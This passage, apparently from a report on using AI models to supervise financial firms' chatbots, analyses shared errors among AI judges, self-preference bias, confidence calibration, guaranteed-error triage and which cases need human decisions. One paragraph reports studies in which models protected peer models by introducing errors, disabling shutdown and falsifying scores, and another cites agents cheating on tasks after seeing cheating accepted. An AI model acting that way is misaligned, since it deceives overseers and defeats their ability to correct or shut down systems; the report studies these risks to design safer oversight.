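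Both studies found that errors become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes in the higher bands. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies. However, the studies compared models available by early 2025, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and didn't establish why the errors converge.

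Newer models still fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small number, a few mistakes in the answer key would change this rate a lot.

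Two models can jointly miss fewer breaches even as their errors become more similar, because better models make fewer errors in total. If two models each miss 10% of breaches with a correlation of 0.3, they jointly miss 3.7%. If better models each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.6, they jointly miss 3.1%. But the second model now catches only 38% of the breaches the first one misses, down from 63%. A regulator therefore gains less from adding a second model as models improve and their errors become more similar.

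### Leniency towards their own output, relatives and peers

A judge may also favour a text that resembles its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the names evidently does not remove this bias, which fell only slightly when the researchers revealed them, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 on the questions they compared.

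Regulators mostly need a verdict on a single output rather than a ranking, and the evidence that judges favour their own answers is less uniform for such verdicts. When the same eight judges scored answers out of five, only four clearly scored their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 0.32 to 0.67 points. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the others did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of chatbots, found a similar split. A Gemini judge gave its own responses an average of 4.14, compared with 3.16 from two other judges, while GPT-5 and Claude scored their own responses slightly harshly.

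AI judges can favour their own output even when they mark it against a checklist. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave 12 AI judges yes-or-no criteria that an ordinary program could verify, such as whether a text avoided commas or some code passed a test. On the coding criteria, most judges were more likely to pass output that failed a criterion if the output was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but it judged 97% of these criteria correctly, so the ratio compares two small numbers. On the writing criteria, the bias was much weaker and was statistically clear for only two judges. In medical chats, criteria that described a fault were more vulnerable to this bias than criteria that described a merit. This is a concern for regulators because a rule against misleading customers describes a fault.

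AI judges also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared pairs of answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges. This may be partly because text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. The effect shrank by 61% when the researchers adjusted for that.

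Models that look unconnected can be related because one was trained on the other's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the three large models as judges, two at a time. In the two pairings that included Gemini, the judges rated the models trained on their answers 16% to 28% above the average of the two judges' ratings. The pairing of GPT-4o with Llama showed almost no effect. A bank that buys a small, cheap model may not know whose answers its developer used, and the regulator is even less likely to know.

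The regulator can avoid one form of leniency fairly easily. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate their own work as safer and more correct when they review it in the conversation in which they produced it. In one test this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions. The effect was weak or absent for work by other models or by people, so a supervising model that reads a firm's output in a fresh conversation should mostly avoid it. Regulators that let firms' agents report to their own should be wary when an agent certifies its own work, because the bias would still apply there.

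There is also more worrying evidence that models sometimes protect one another, though it is harder to apply to supervision. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested acted to protect another model, using methods that included introducing errors and disabling shutdown processes. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models falsified a peer's scores when they thought nobody was watching. These experiments don't show how often an ordinary compliance check would trigger such behaviour. But the situations are somewhat similar, because a compliance verdict could take a firm's chatbot out of service.

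### Different suppliers and panels

Buying the supervising model from a different supplier than the supervised one removes most of the favour that models show to their own output and family, but it does little about shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher.

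This follows from the formula, because changing the supplier can lower *c* but lowers *p*² only if the new model is also more accurate. Individual pairs in the study jointly accepted from 0.5% to 29% of false claims, a far wider range than the difference between families. A regulator would do better to measure joint errors for the pairs it is considering than to choose by supplier.

A panel of several models seems to offer more protection. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the reference. If *n* judges have an average correlation *c* between their errors, the panel is worth about

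*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6.

Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72% of the time, no better than its best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the answers counted as errors are minority readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, though, because even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

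A regulator should not close a case with extra confidence just because every model on its panel passed it. Chen proved that panels with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member is wrong, so the regulator cannot work out that rate from the average correlation between pairs. It has to count the joint failures directly, on material that people have judged.

The voting rule also matters. Under a majority vote or an average score, a lenient judge can help override another judge who noticed a breach, and *aipsy-judge* warns that an equal-weight average inherits the blind spot of its most lenient member. If one flag is enough to escalate a case, a lenient judge can't cancel a stricter judge's flag, but false alarms accumulate, as in the table above. The judges should probably also decide separately. This is an inference from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread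 of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), in which 94% of AI agents working on programming tasks cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

### Specialised classifiers and direct checks

The probes in Gorbett and colleagues' study partly test whether a simpler model trained for one task makes different mistakes from a general chatbot. Compared with the models' ordinary written verdicts at the same overall acceptance rate, the probes reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from higher accuracy, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

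Because a probe reads a language model's internal activity, it may share that model's errors. A classifier trained from scratch on cases labelled by human supervisors could be more independent, but it would detect only the kinds of breach in its training data. If another language model supplied the labels to save money, the classifier could also learn to miss the same breaches as that model.

A program can answer some questions without a language model. It can recalculate an interest payment, look up a fee in a product database or check whether a firm is authorised. In the savings-account case, it could compare the chatbot's "free of charge" with the recorded withdrawal penalty and find the contradiction, no matter how many language models misread the clause. The judges in Pombal and colleagues' study made mistakes even on the coding and writing criteria, which a program could have checked.

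Errors can still occur outside the calculation. A model usually has to notice a claim about fees in the answer and pass the right figures to the program, and any claim it misses goes unchecked. The database may contain the same mistakes as the firm's own records. A lookup also can't show whether an accurate answer misleads a customer.

Checking models for contradictions is another way to find shared errors without expert labels. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to two models separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. On three of the study's data sets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. A regulator could similarly ask both models whether an answer agrees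 with the account terms and, in a new conversation, whether it contradicts them. The check can't expose a mistake that both models make consistently, because they then accept one statement and reject the other, just as they would if they were right.

### When the regulator and the market use the same suppliers

A regulator can avoid the supplier that one bank uses, but it may not be able to avoid those that the whole market relies on. Mills warns that shared reliance on similar models and infrastructure could create "common points of failure" across the financial system. The Review proposes AI-enabled supervision partly to spot these points of failure, but this works less well if the regulator's agents run on the same models.

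A supplier's update could make its model misread clauses about early withdrawal, so that chatbots at a dozen banks start telling customers that withdrawals are free. The regulator's supervising model is meant to detect such market-wide faults, but if it had received the same update, it would misread the clauses too and pass these answers. The number of flags would then stay flat while more customers were misled.

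A shared supplier could also distort competition. If the supervising model is more lenient towards models from its own family, a bank that uses the same supplier will receive fewer flags than a rival whose chatbot behaves equally well. Firms that noticed would have a reason to switch to that supplier. If they did, the market would become more concentrated and the supervising model would miss the shared errors at more firms.

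The regulator could maintain a second supervising model from a different supplier and avoid updating both models at once. It could also ask firms which models they use and compare the missed errors in its audit sample by supplier. Their answers would help but wouldn't reveal every connection between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

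## How triage picks out ambiguous cases

Some breaches will get past every model a regulator runs, so the routing rule has to pick out the verdicts a person should check. The simplest rule escalates every flag and closes every pass, so no person sees the breaches the models missed. A better rule would also escalate the passes most likely to be wrong. This requires a *confidence signal*, a score for each verdict that tends to be lower when the verdict is wrong.

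### Where confidence scores come from

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the supervising model for one, called its *stated confidence*. For example, the model approves the chatbot's answer about the savings account and gives a confidence of 95%.

Software can also calculate a score from the probabilities a language model produces as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If the verdict is a single word, the probabilities of "pass" and "breach" at that point show how close the decision was. Not every supplier gives customers access to these *token probabilities*.

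Alternatively, the regulator can run the model on the same case several times and use the share of runs that pass the answer as the confidence score. If seven runs out of ten pass it, the score is 70%. Identical reruns show only how consistent the model is, though, and a model can be consistently wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that runs of the same judge agreed 86% of the time, while different judges agreed only 76% of the time. The regulator can learn more by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the wording of the instructions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. None of JEV's verdicts changed in 96 identical reruns, but 4 of 48 changed when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

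A model has good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 600 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 at 70% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

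Triage also needs scores that separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and gives every verdict a confidence of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which cases to escalate. Researchers measure separation with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at separating the two, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

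*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared several confidence signals from four open models choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.80 across three data sets. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities raised the AUROCs to between 0.69 and 0.82. Stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50, no better than chance. Yet on one data set, the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest calibration error of the four signals. A regulator that looked only at calibration would have chosen a signal that didn't separate good verdicts from bad ones.

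Newer models can do much better. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to state a probability for each verdict, its probabilities had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91 on three tasks. They also rescaled JEV's probabilities using small sets of labelled cases. On new cases, this improved the probabilities for one task and made them worse for the other two, so a regulator should check any such correction on cases that weren't used to make it.

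### Missing knowledge and real disagreement

Low confidence, such as a score of 55%, can mean that the model lacks information or that informed people disagree about the case. If a supervising model has no information about the terms of a new kind of account, its confidence about whether withdrawals are free should be low, but a supervisor with the terms could settle the question in a minute. Experts would disagree about whether the small-print risk warning in the bond advertisement is prominent enough, even if the model had all the information it needed. Researchers usually call the first kind of uncertainty *epistemic* and the second *aleatoric*.

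Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried to separate disagreement among experts from gaps in the model's knowledge, using a task with exactly known answers. GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls of each would fall. The spread of a die's results represented expert disagreement, and the distance between the prediction and the die's true odds measured what the model didn't know.

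| What the description revealed about the die | Model's error (0 to 2) | Stated confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Little more than that it was weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| The direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Nearly everything | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The model was most confident when it had no information, and across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. Escalating the low-confidence cases did no better than choosing cases at random.

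Lail had more success with a small statistical model fitted to existing human labels. It estimates how far to trust the judge's prediction on each kind of case and counts every human label as further evidence. Its estimate of the judge's ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the judge's real error and only 0.08 with disagreement. As labels came in, this estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.05 while the estimate of disagreement barely moved, as it should, because more labels add knowledge about a case but don't make experts agree. However, Lail gave the model the type of description each die had, which helped it.

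The advantage was less clear on real human disagreement. Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and sent a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Choosing them by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did almost as well.

The more useful clues to missing knowledge therefore come from outside the model, such as how many similar cases experts have already judged. Another clue is whether looking something up removes the doubt. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), AI judges that were unsure about a question searched the web and tried again before abstaining. With errors capped at 20%, this let Qwen3-8B, a small model, decide 82% of the questions in one data set, up from 7%. In 14% to 29% of cases, however, the search increased the judge's uncertainty. A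 regulator's system could likewise look up the account terms or the relevant rule, and refer the case to a person only if the doubt remained.

Real disagreement is harder to detect. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research by Ni and colleagues in which language models generally struggled to predict where people would disagree. Some signals do reflect it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "hard to say", and they hesitated over the same aspects of legal philosophy as the human annotators. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had an AI judge imitate several annotators and give no verdict when the imitations were too divided. An average of 81.5% of real annotators chose the majority answer on the cases left undecided, compared with 90.2% on the cases the judge decided.

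Cases with unclear evidence and cases with unclear definitions may both need human judgement, but not necessarily from the same person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a content-moderation system whose model can answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, while unclear definitions prompt an update to the policy. A regulator could likewise send a file with unclear evidence to a specialist and a recurring dispute about small print to the people who write its guidance.

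### When a review is worth its cost

How much doubt justifies a review depends on the cost of a miss. Let *q* be the estimated chance that an output is a breach, *L* the loss if the system clears a breach, and *R* the cost of a review. Closing the case has an expected cost of *qL*. Escalating it costs *R*, provided that reviewers catch every breach. The regulator should therefore escalate when

*qL* > *R*, or equivalently *q* > *R*/*L*.

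If a missed breach costs 1,000 and a review costs 10, review is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above 1%. A pass to which the model assigns a 97% probability should go to a person, because it has a 3% chance of being a breach.

Reviewers also miss some breaches. If they catch only a share *r*, escalation costs *R* + *q*(1 − *r*)*L*, and the threshold rises to *R*/(*rL*). For reviewers who catch 85%, the threshold is 10/850, or about 1.2%. Weaker review makes escalation less worthwhile, so the same budget provides less protection.

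In the million-output example, about 0.1% of the cleared cases are breaches. At these prices, reviewing every cleared case would cost more than nine times the loss it could prevent. But suppose a confidence signal picks out 20,000 cleared cases that contain 400 of the 1,000 missed breaches. Reviewing those cases costs 200,000. Reviewers who catch 85% of the breaches find 340 and prevent losses of 340,000.

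A threshold that suits one setting can be badly wrong in another. Bachar and colleagues estimated that a moderation error cost about 1.6 times as much as a review, and found that the cheapest policy was to trust the model whenever it was roughly more likely to be right than wrong. A regulator that adopted this policy would clear an output with a 40% chance of being a breach.

A threshold as low as 1% also requires scores that can distinguish a 0.5% chance of a breach from a 2% chance. A calibration test that sorts verdicts into ten equal bands of confidence wouldn't show whether they can, because both would fall in the top band. The loss is also uncertain and varies from case to case. If a lost pension counts as 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%, which is probably finer than any score can measure, so it may be simpler to send all pension cases to people, whatever the model's confidence.

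*Learning to defer* allows *r* in the formula to differ between cases, whereas the rule so far has assumed that reviewers are equally good at all of them. The system trains on past cases that have a model's verdict, a reviewer's verdict and a reliable answer, then estimates whether the model or the reviewer would do better on each new case.

Suppose the AI passes two conversations, each with a 2% chance of containing a breach. If the possible breach is a misquoted fee, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, a review prevents an average loss of 19 and costs 10. If it is a slight bias towards the bank's own products, which reviewers catch only 30% of the time from a single conversation, the review prevents an average loss of 6 and isn't worth doing. The regulator would do better to look for that bias by comparing thousands of conversations. The drawback of learning to defer is that it needs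 data from reviewers judging many cases for which the regulator already has a more reliable answer than theirs.

### How a judge can come with a guarantee

The cost rule works only if *q* is accurate, and confidence scores often aren't. *Selective evaluation* therefore uses labelled cases to set a confidence threshold. The regulator chooses the threshold by checking how often the judge was wrong on those cases, and the judge then decides only cases that score above it. Jung and colleagues developed a version for LLM judges that predict which of two AI-written texts most people would prefer.

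The confidence score comes from *simulated annotators*. In the main set-up, the judge sees five examples of one annotator's past choices and predicts what that person would choose now. It repeats this for five annotators, and the average of the predictions gives both the verdict and the confidence. Confidence falls if one prediction differs from the other four. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, this method had a calibration error of 0.095 on one data set, compared with 0.217 for token probabilities. The error was still only 0.113 when the examples contained random choices, so imitating real people explains only part of the gain, and much of it seems to come from varying the prompt.

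To choose the threshold in their main experiments, the researchers took 500 cases with human labels and started near 1, where the judge decides almost nothing. They gradually lowered the threshold and counted how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases it would decide. Because a small sample can understate disagreement, they compared the target with an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement rather than with the observed rate.

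Suppose a regulator permits 10% disagreement and accepts a 10% chance of underestimating the true rate. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 labelled cases and gets 13 wrong, a rate of 6.5% with an upper limit of about 9%. At the next threshold, it decides 240 and gets 20 wrong. The observed rate of 8.3% is within the target, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the regulator keeps the stricter threshold.

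To save money, Jung and colleagues then arranged three judges in a cascade, from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. When a judge's confidence is below its threshold, the case moves to the next judge. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the case gets no verdict, and in a regulator's system it would go to a person. The researchers set each threshold on the labelled cases that the earlier judges had left undecided. As long as no judge exceeds the permitted rate of disagreement on the cases it decides, the whole cascade can't exceed it either.

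The result is a guarantee that

P(judge agrees with people | judge decides the case) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted rate of disagreement. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of drawing an unrepresentative set of labelled cases. The researchers set δ at 10% and repeated each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data, so at least 900 runs should have met the target.

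| Task | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Verdicts that needed GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Chatbot answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

A cruder policy used GPT-4-turbo alone and accepted its verdict whenever its confidence reached the target. This policy met the target in 42% of runs on the summaries and 0.1% of runs on ChatArena. The guarantee is therefore worth having, but with it these judges, which date from 2023 and 2024, left between 37% and 57% of cases undecided. Even at the lower rate, people would have to review more than 360,000 of every million outputs.

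### Later versions and current models

Some of that loss of coverage is unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, sets out a minimum. If a model would be wrong on a share μ of all cases and the regulator permits a share α among those it decides, the model must leave at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases undecided. It can do this well only if its confidence scores put the wrong verdicts below the right ones.

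The formula shows how far better scores could reduce the number of undecided cases. On one data set in *SCOPE*, Llama-3.1-70B was wrong about 23% of the time when it decided every case. To get its error rate down to 10%, it had to leave at least 15% of cases undecided, but it actually left 46%. Most of the difference comes from correct verdicts with low scores and wrong ones with high scores. The guarantee in *SCOPE* is weaker than Jung and colleagues'. It keeps the error rate within the target on average across the sets of labelled cases a regulator might have drawn, so the rate could still exceed the target with the set the regulator did draw.

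Other work is closer to a regulator's task. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from a choice between two answers to a choice among several. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* covers single factual answers that are either right or wrong, and its average error rates stayed within the target in every configuration tested. But with a 5% limit on errors, none of its four judges, each with 14 billion parameters or fewer, decided more than 21% of the questions on any data set.

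Results are better with current models. Li and colleagues set a confidence threshold in advance, let JEV decide the pairs above it, and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. JEV sent on 31% of 1,610 pairs, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of questions, where JEV alone was 14 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6, it sent on 74% and the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy. The system escalated more of the harder questions, as a regulator would want. But the escalated cases went to a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show how many would still have needed a person.

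### What the guarantee leaves out

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a paper on predicting court judgments, describes such methods as exactly what an "auto-clear gate" needs, because they hold the error rate in the automated cases to a chosen level. A regulator needs the gate to do more than limit this error rate.

The guaranteed rate is an average over all the cases the judge decides. A judge could agree with experts on 95% of cases about current accounts and 45% of cases about pensions. If pensions made up a tenth of the decided cases, overall agreement would be 90%. The regulator could set a separate threshold for pensions, but it would need enough labelled pension cases to do so.

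The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by setting thresholds on the answers of some chatbots and applying them to the answers of others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, although at a target of 90% agreement it decided only 31.8% of cases. Kotte tested a larger change by carrying thresholds from one data set to another. Of the 16 transfers where the model's basic error rate was above the target, 14 failed to meet the target. New products and model updates could cause similar changes after a regulator starts using a system.

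A more basic problem is that the guarantee is about agreement, which is a poor measure of missed breaches when breaches are rare. If 1% of outputs are breaches, a judge that clears every output would satisfy a 95% guarantee with full coverage and still miss every breach.

A triage system could meet a published error target without finding any of the cases it is looking for. In *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, Atri (2026) built a system that sorts contract clauses into compliant, non-compliant and needing review. It reads contracts rather than AI output, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Only about 0.6% of the clauses belonged to the class the system was looking for, and Atri allowed an error rate of up to 2% among automatic decisions. A system that always answered "no" would have been wrong on only 0.6% of clauses, which is within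 that limit. Atri guarded against this in training by giving the rare class 200 times the weight, and reports that the best version found about 98% of it, although the error limit did not require this.

### A separate limit on missed breaches

A regulator can instead set the threshold using only known breaches. It collects outputs that experts have judged to be breaches, runs the supervising model on them and counts how many the system would clear at each threshold. It then applies the same kind of upper limit as before, but to the share of breaches cleared. The judge that clears everything now fails because it clears 100% of the breaches.

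Medical researchers already use limits of this kind. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) describes a system that suggests possible findings to a clinician and lengthens the list until the expected rate of missed findings is within a set limit. The clinician still makes the final decision.

To be 95% confident that the system clears no more than 5% of breaches, a regulator would need to test it on 59 labelled breaches and find that it clears none. A system that cleared 5% of breaches would have about a 5% chance of passing that test. If one output in 100 is a breach, finding 59 at random means reading about 5,900 outputs. Using past enforcement cases would take less work, but the 5% limit would then apply only to the kinds of breach that the regulator already knows how to find.

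Meeting the limit can also require a lot of human review. If the model gives some breaches the same high scores as harmless outputs, the system can catch those breaches only by escalating the harmless outputs too. In the worst case, the only threshold that satisfies the limit sends nearly everything to people. The regulator would at least learn that the model isn't fit to clear cases alone, which a guarantee about agreement could have hidden.

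The regulator may also want to limit the share of cleared cases that are breaches, which is different from the share of breaches that the system misses. In the million-output example, the system misses 10% of breaches, but only 0.1% of cleared cases are breaches. A promise that "99% of cleared cases are acceptable" would be true even if the system cleared every output, because 99% of all outputs are acceptable.

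### Confidently wrong verdicts

Every method so far escalates cases in which the model has low confidence, so no human reviews a case when the model is confident but wrong. The table shows how many of the errors made by three AI judges in Li and colleagues' study came with at least 90% confidence. JudgeBench contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and RewardBench contains more ordinary comparisons.

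| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Errors made with high confidence | Accuracy on RewardBench | Errors made with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 78.6% | 12% | 92.5% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 25% | 92.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 68% | 94.3% | 53% |

On JudgeBench, the two stronger models made fewer errors than JEV, but a larger share of their errors were made with high confidence. A regulator that used Gemini 3.1 Pro and escalated every verdict below 90% confidence would still have accepted about two-thirds of the model's errors on those questions.

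Raising the confidence threshold helps only up to a point. JEV gave its maximum score to 2,332 of 4,850 items and was wrong on 2.2% of those 2,332. If a supervising model's most confident passes had the same error rate, they would still exceed the 1% error threshold in the cost rule. Some of JEV's errors probably reflect faulty labels, since human checks found many mistakes in one of the data sets. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items, so a second opinion from GPT-6 would have changed almost nothing.

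Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same pattern when they compared JEV with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On JEV's most confident errors, 96% of the other models' verdicts repeated the mistake, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same suppliers also repeated these errors. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, sending JEV's doubtful cases to one of the three models gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. A cascade of models can save a regulator money, but its confident errors need a check from outside the cascade.

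Confident errors are more likely when a wrong answer is well written or when evidence is missing, and both conditions are common in supervision. When JEV was at least 90% confident, its error rate was 7.9% if the wrong answer in a pair was the more elaborate one and 1.5% if the right answer was. Chatbots write fluently even when their advice is wrong. Li and colleagues gave JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 no reference material and asked them to find false statements in general answers. The judges were right only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was 91% to 96%. A supervising model that receives a chatbot's answer without the account terms may be just as confident, and the case would then close without anyone noticing that the terms were missing.

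Software can check for missing documents before the AI gives a verdict. To find the remaining confident errors, the regulator has to select cases on some basis other than confidence, such as by subject or at random. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 misses in the million-output example have the highest confidence score. A random audit sample of 1% of the cleared cases would take about 785 hours to read and would contain about four of these misses. That might be enough to reveal the problem, but the other 396 cases would remain closed.

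## Decisions reserved for people whatever the model's confidence

Choosing cases for human review by subject can catch some errors the model makes confidently, but a regulator may also want a person to decide a case when the model is confident and right. Suppose a financial adviser instructs her firm's chatbot to recommend her brother's property fund to every client. The instruction is in the chatbot's logs, the supervising model flags the advice with 99% confidence, and every expert agrees with the model. The FCA could ban her from the industry for this. Before it does, she should be able to put her side to a person who can change the outcome.

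The adviser's case isn't ambiguous, but it is *sensitive*, meaning that its subject or consequences call for a human decision. (This is unrelated to a model's sensitivity, the share of breaches it flags.) A regulator that let agents act alone on high-confidence flags to save reviewers' time would have to make an exception for her, because she is owed a hearing even if it leaves the verdict unchanged. The cost rule for escalation can't justify that exception, because it counts only the losses a review might prevent and so gives such a hearing no value.

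Other clear cases need a person because deciding whether there was a breach is only part of the decision. A bank may discover its chatbot's mistake, refund every customer and report itself. The breach is certain, but the regulator still has to choose between a fine, a warning and no action, and a confidence score about the breach doesn't help with that choice. The first case about a new product can be just as clear, but every other firm will learn from the outcome what to expect. Children's cases deserve human attention even when the model passes the output. A 13-year-old who gets bad advice from a savings app is unlikely to notice or complain, so an error would probably go uncorrected.

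Public trust is another reason to reserve some decisions for people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), Karanicolas (2024) argues that agencies may have to give up some efficiency to keep their legitimacy. Taxpayers and firms mostly comply voluntarily, and they are more likely to accept an unwelcome decision from a body they consider fair.

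### Routing by fixed rule

The usual way to protect such cases is a fixed rule that sends a whole category to people, whatever the model's verdict or confidence. A regulator can define the category in several ways:

| Basis of the rule | Example | What the system has to know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All advice about pension transfers | What the conversation is about | A chat about a current account turns to pensions halfway through |
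| Severity | Any possible loss above £10,000 | The amount at risk | The customer mentions a £50 fee but not the investment behind it |
| Reversibility | Account closures and bans | What will follow from the decision | Closing a complaint looks harmless, but a deadline for compensation passes |
| Affected group | Children and recently bereaved people | Who the customer is | The customer hasn't told the bank |

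Fixed rules have advantages over confidence thresholds. Firms can read them, auditors can check whether staff followed them, and a new version of the model doesn't change them. EU legislators took the same approach in the AI Act. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses by subject, including recruitment, education and migration (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*).

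The rules are also crude. "All advice about pensions" includes the reply to a customer who asks when the pensions helpline opens. The regulator can narrow the category, but each exception gives the system another judgement to make. The more serious weakness, shown in the table's third column, is that a person or a model has to recognise that a case belongs to the category before the rule can apply. With a million outputs, a model usually does this.

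### A complaint that looks routine

Suppose the FCA sends every case of possible financial abuse to a person. An 84-year-old customer complains to her bank's chatbot that she can't log in. She adds that her son changed the password when he "took over the money", and asks to have her statements by post again. The chatbot apologises, explains how to reset the password and tells her where to request paper statements.

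The FCA's system first labels the complaint "account access", a routine topic, because most of the message is about a password and statements. The supervising model then checks the chatbot's instructions against the bank's procedures, finds them accurate and passes the answer with 98% confidence, and the case closes. The rule on financial abuse never applies because the system has no label for possible abuse. A lower confidence threshold wouldn't help either, since the model is right about the question it received.

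Such errors could be common even with a fairly good labelling model. Suppose 5,000 of a million outputs belong to a sensitive category. The labelling model recognises 80% of them and wrongly puts 2% of the other outputs in the category. People review 4,000 sensitive cases and 19,900 ordinary ones, which takes nearly 2,000 hours at five minutes each. The remaining 1,000 sensitive cases go through the normal routing rule. If the supervising model flags them at the same rate as other outputs in the million-output example, about 940 will close without a person reviewing them.

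The regulator could make the labelling model more cautious. If it recognised 95% of sensitive cases but mislabelled 10% of the rest as sensitive, only 250 sensitive cases would be handled under the normal rule, but review time would rise to almost 8,700 hours. Each additional sensitive case caught would require about nine hours of reading.

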